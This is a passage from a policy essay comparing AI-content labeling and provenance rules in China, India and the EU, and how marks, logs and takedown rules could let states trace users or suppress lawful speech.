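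Enforcing the ban would again raise the question of how to treat derivatives. A contractor might use an American company's model that began as Qwen or was trained on Qwen's answers, and a bill of materials will reveal this only if every supplier knew and disclosed it. Congress is also considering a milder bill that doesn't depend on tracing every copy. The bill, which advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

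## Provenance rules as an instrument of state control

Officials can use a registry to find out which models companies offer to the public, and a marking rule to find out whose system made a particular file and sometimes which customer asked for it. Police could therefore use the same record that warns viewers about a fake to find the author of a cartoon. Human rights groups warn that governments could trace people, stop them from publishing without a record, and remove or dismiss content that has none. Some of these powers are now law, but there is much less evidence that officials have used them against lawful speech.

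### From a file to a person

The provider code and reference number in a Chinese file's metadata don't name the user. To find the user, an investigator would have to:

1. read the code and the number from the file
2. ask the provider which account produced the content with that number
3. get the phone number or identity document behind the account, which China's 2022 deep synthesis rules oblige providers to check

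The second step depends on the provider's logs. Article 9 of the Measures, in AGORA's translation, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months when they supply output without a visible label. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes a wider duty to log everything users generate. Older law provides some basis for this wider duty, since the deep synthesis rules require providers to store logs and the Cybersecurity Law sets a six-month minimum for network logs.

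Article 12 requires providers to strengthen "label information sharing" to fight crime, but it doesn't specify a recipient. The Oxford study takes this to mean sharing with the authorities. That reading is plausible because Article 13 lists the police among the enforcing agencies, and Chinese law already obliges companies to assist police investigations.

The regulator openly wants traceability. Yu Yonghe of the CAC writes, in Geopolitechs' translation, that the system can show whether AI made a piece of content, who generated it and where. Yu says this is useful, for example, in intellectual property disputes and in cases of forged court evidence or refund fraud in online shopping. In the first four months, large services gave users more than a billion files carrying AI marks. But neither Yu nor the Oxford study gives an example of police using a reference number to find a critic of the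 government.

Such a search could also lead to the wrong person. Because the mark may be unprotected, someone could copy the code and number from one user's picture into another file. The Measures forbid forging marks, but that would hardly deter someone trying to frame another person.

The United States has an older example of marks that identify a machine. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, decoded a pattern of tiny yellow dots that some color laser printers add to every page. The dots record the date, the time and the printer's serial number. The Secret Service confirmed that the dots were an anti-counterfeiting measure. EFF warned that they would also make it easier for governments to find dissidents who print pamphlets.

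In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a leaked National Security Agency report with the printer's tracking dots still on it. According to the investigators' affidavit, an internal audit showed that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from a work computer. The agency's logs were enough to identify a suspect without the dots, so a government that wants to trace people may gain more from rules about logs than from rules about marks.

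### Identifiers in India

India's rules on synthetic media took effect on February 20, 2026, as amendments to the country's IT Rules, which govern "intermediaries" such as social networks and other online services. The amendments cover audio and visual material that a computer has created or altered so that it shows a person or event viewers could not tell from a real one. According to the law firm JSA (2026), this material must carry a prominent label and, as far as is technically feasible, permanent metadata that includes a unique identifier for the computer system that made or changed it.

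WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) objects that the identifier in the metadata names the platform but doesn't explain what the AI did. A human rights group that uses a generative tool to subtitle its footage could end up with a file tied to that tool's operator, with no record that the footage is genuine. The rules don't prevent the government from making companies match identifiers to accounts. They also bar companies from letting users remove the metadata, so someone at risk would have no lawful way to delete the identifier.

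A separate clause covers disclosing the names of users who break the rules. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights group, says in a statement reproduced in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* that the clause "mandates" disclosure to complainants who claim to be victims, without a court order. But Vikaspedia, the government's information portal, says in *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* that disclosure happens only where other law requires it and with due process.

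Given the qualification, IFF's word "mandates" seems too strong. But WITNESS, which also notes the qualification, points out that a company doesn't have to warn users before identifying them, and that users have no procedure for contesting the identification. A complainant posing as a victim could exploit this to unmask a journalist. The text creates this risk, but neither organization cites a case of it.

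### Declaring a file before posting it

China requires people who post AI content to declare it, while India requires its largest platforms to ask every uploader whether their content is synthetic. According to Vikaspedia, the platform must get the answer before the post appears, check it with technical tools, and add a label if either the user or the tools identify the content as synthetic. Someone posting a genuine photograph must therefore answer the question and pass the check, although the photograph needs no label.

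That check puts the bystander at the protest at risk. The photograph will be labeled as synthetic if a detector wrongly flags it, and the rules give the bystander no appeal. WITNESS asked for an appeal process and notice to users in November 2025, but the government added neither. It did accept other suggestions, so the final rules exempt routine edits such as color correction and no longer require a visible label to cover 10 percent of the content.

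None of China, India or the EU requires an authenticity credential on a genuine photograph before publication. India has come closest to asking for something similar. Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government advised news sites and streaming services to time-stamp their visuals and take more care with AI content. It had sent similar directions to television channels less than two weeks earlier.

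A time stamp on news footage helps viewers spot old pictures presented as new. Advisories are weaker than rules, but the government may soon make some of them binding. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported in August that the IT ministry might bring in a proposed rule that would require intermediaries to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action. Under such a rule, platforms could have faced penalties for ignoring the ministry's 2024 advisory, which lasted two weeks and told them to seek permission for "unreliable" AI models.

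A March 2026 draft would require labels on synthetic visuals to stay visible for the whole length of the content, according to *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) by SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group. The draft would also lengthen data retention. SFLC.in doubts that anyone can make a label that users cannot remove.

Speaking for the government, junior IT minister Jitin Prasada told parliament in August that labels and traceable metadata let users recognize synthetic material and prevent deception, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). For a person whose face someone has put into a sexual video, the purpose of the rule is to trace the offender. WITNESS accepts that India has the right to regulate synthetic media and supports fast removal of sexual images of children and of intimate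 images shared without consent, but it objects to applying the same measures to everything else.

### Three hours to remove a post

India's February amendment also cut the time platforms have to obey a court order or a reasoned government notice from 36 hours to three. For complaints about nudity or impersonation, it cut the limit from 24 hours to two. The three-hour limit covers all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it.

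IFF argues that nobody can review a post properly in three hours, so platforms will automatically remove too much. The liability rules strengthen this argument. A platform that knowingly lets unlabeled synthetic content through may lose its legal immunity for what users post, while one that removes content to comply with the rules keeps it. Platforms therefore risk less by wrongly deleting a post than by wrongly keeping one, which could expose them to a lawsuit.

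The rules ban synthetic content that misrepresents a person or event in a manner "likely to deceive", and IFF fears that officials could apply this to parody and political commentary. Labeling does not exempt content in the banned categories. The EU, by contrast, lets evidently satirical works carry a less obtrusive disclosure.

IFF issued its statement the day the government published the rules, and WITNESS wrote before they took effect, so both were predicting what officials and platforms would do. The best evidence of what has happened since comes from a Delhi High Court case, reported on November 25 in webindia123's *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision* (2026). Manu Jain, who runs social media for the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, alleges that Meta automatically blocked ordinary posts because they contained the name or picture of Rahul Gandhi,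 who leads the opposition in the lower house of parliament. The posts included birthday wishes, a wedding invitation to Gandhi and material about a lecture at the University of Chicago. The lecture post disappeared and came back on the same day.

The court had not ruled on these allegations. Jain is challenging another part of the February amendment, one that doesn't concern missing marks. It requires large platforms to find and remove copies of material that officials have already blocked, but only if the copies are "exactly identical" to the original. If Jain is right about the posts, either Meta's system matched far more loosely than the rule requires, or somebody ordered the removal of a wedding invitation without telling the people who posted it. Jain is asking the court to make the government and Meta disclose the orders or keywords. A platform's tool for checking AI declarations could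 fail in the same way, without users being able to see why.

India also has a faster channel for removal notices, a portal called Sahyog that the government formalized in October 2025 and that many agencies and state governments use. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) cites IFF's prediction that Sahyog will become the main instrument of censorship because it is simpler than the older blocking procedure and lacks hearings and public disclosure.

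### Police and "rumors" in China

According to the Oxford study, China's CAC mostly pursues companies, while the Ministry of Public Security pursues users in a separate series of campaigns. Police warn, summon and penalize people who make false news with AI. These campaigns don't directly enforce the labeling Measures. The offense is spreading a falsehood, so police could still act against someone who properly labeled a false picture.

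The rules endanger lawful speech because the authorities decide what is false. Many countries would punish some of the conduct in the published cases, such as inventing rumors about businesses, as fraud or defamation. In the Yangzhou case, police acted against a false claim that AI had made the drifting-car video, which was real. The same power would let them punish someone who correctly said that an official video was fake.

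The Oxford study doesn't name anyone punished for lawful criticism or satire under the labeling rules, but it covers how companies comply, so this is weak evidence that no such cases exist. The closest example it includes is the broadcasting regulator's crackdown on AI alterations of classic films and television programs. Some of those clips may have been parodies, but the study doesn't describe them.

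Chinese authorities also remove a lot of political material under laws unrelated to AI, so a censor doesn't need a missing label to take down a post. The main risk the labeling system adds for critics is therefore that it leaves a trail from a picture to the account that made it.

### Witnesses who cannot safely sign

*Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, which WITNESS published in 2019 when companies were starting to build signing tools, sets out 14 dilemmas. They include the risks that governments use the tools for surveillance, that people with old or modified phones are shut out, and that people who choose not to sign are not believed. The last could happen without any law, because editors, courts and viewers may come to expect signing even while it remains voluntary. A witness who stays anonymous for good reason would then lose credibility.

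Defenders of credentials reply that a signed record doesn't have to name anyone. Google's Pixel phones sign without a user account and use a new key for each picture. WITNESS itself recommends open standards such as C2PA and considers them compatible with protecting rights if records leave out personal information by default and rights-holders control what goes in. It disagrees with India's approach more than with signing.

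The reply is correct about the signature, but the rest of a C2PA record can still help identify who took a picture, because it may include the camera model, the time and an earlier version of the picture. In a village where only one person owns that model of phone, that alone could identify them. A witness needs to be able to remove such details without losing the signature or breaking the law.

The EU offers the strongest official answer to the concern that AI marks could serve state control. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) states that the marking duty focuses on how content was made, "not on who created" it. Providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection, and they should delete any other personal data once detection is finished. They also don't have to record a file's full history.

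Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a company must delete anything submitted to its detector immediately after the check, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). A lawyer can therefore test a sensitive video without leaving a copy with the company. The code also guarantees police free and unlimited use of the detectors, but each detector shows only whether its own company's system made the content.

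Two weaknesses remain. The guidelines cover personal data used for marking and detection, but a company may keep separate account records for billing or security. Police with a lawful order could perhaps compare those records with the time stamp in a file's signed metadata. The AI Act also exempts systems that the law authorizes for detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime, so a European police force may lawfully produce an unmarked fake.

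### Three designs compared

| | China | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mark records | AI status, provider's name or code, reference number, last platform | Unique identifier for the system that made or changed the content | AI status, with a time stamp where possible, and no information about the creator |
| Who can read it | Anyone with a metadata viewer, but only the provider can match the number to an account | Depends on each company's format, since the rules name no common standard | Anyone, through a free detector, though companies may limit text detectors to experts |
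| How long records last | Logs of output without visible labels for at least six months | Metadata permanently. Removed posts and closed accounts' details for 180 days, which a draft would extend | No user logs required for marking. Files submitted to detectors deleted at once |
| What happens to unmarked content | Notice only after a declaration or traces of AI | Declaration and check before publication on large platforms, then a label if found synthetic | No notice or removal for lacking a mark |

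Chinese and EU marks can look alike to a viewer, since both show that AI made a picture. The difference matters to the person who requested the picture, because the reference number in the Chinese mark can point to their account. California's law also requires a unique identifier, along with the date and time, so a Californian file could point to an account in much the same way. How easily officials could trace it depends on the provider's logs and on the legal order they need to see them.

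According to the European Commission's guidelines, a label should not influence whether a platform treats a picture as illegal. A marked picture can still be defamatory, and the lack of a mark is not in itself a reason to remove a picture. India's rules, by contrast, require platforms to police labels, so a failure to label can be a reason to remove otherwise lawful content.

### Models that leave no log

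When someone runs an open-weight model at home, investigators have no provider to ask for account details, server logs or a list that matches reference numbers to people. Even if the software writes an identifier into the picture, nobody else has a record of who received it.

Generating images locally with a downloaded model protects a cartoonist who wants to mock an official. The company behind a commercial Chinese service knows the user's identity, receives the prompt and the picture, and filters sensitive subjects. When the model runs locally, the company learns nothing. The protection ends when the cartoonist posts the picture, because the platform has its own record of the account and internet address used to upload it. If the cartoonist uses the same phone number for everything, that number can link the account to them.

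The same privacy protects fraudsters and people who make sexual images of classmates. Regulators can trace a complaint about a commercial service to the customer who used it, but they can trace a locally made file only to the first account that posted it. This is a serious objection, and it explains why rule-makers keep looking for someone further up the chain to hold responsible.

India's rules cover any intermediary offering a "computer resource" that may enable the creation of synthetic content. WITNESS thinks this could include model developers, although in practice the burden falls on platforms. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *India's 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026) that the same duties apply at every level of the supply chain and that suppliers further up often can't see what users make. Developers who have only published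 a model's weights can never see this.

WITNESS also wants developers to add provenance signals when content is created, so that platforms depend less on unreliable detectors. This could work for open-weight models without exposing their users if the mark identified only the model, as a watermark trained into an image model's decoder does. Viewers could learn which model made a picture, but the police could not use the watermark to trace the person who made it, even in a fraud case. Users could also remove the watermark by training the model further.
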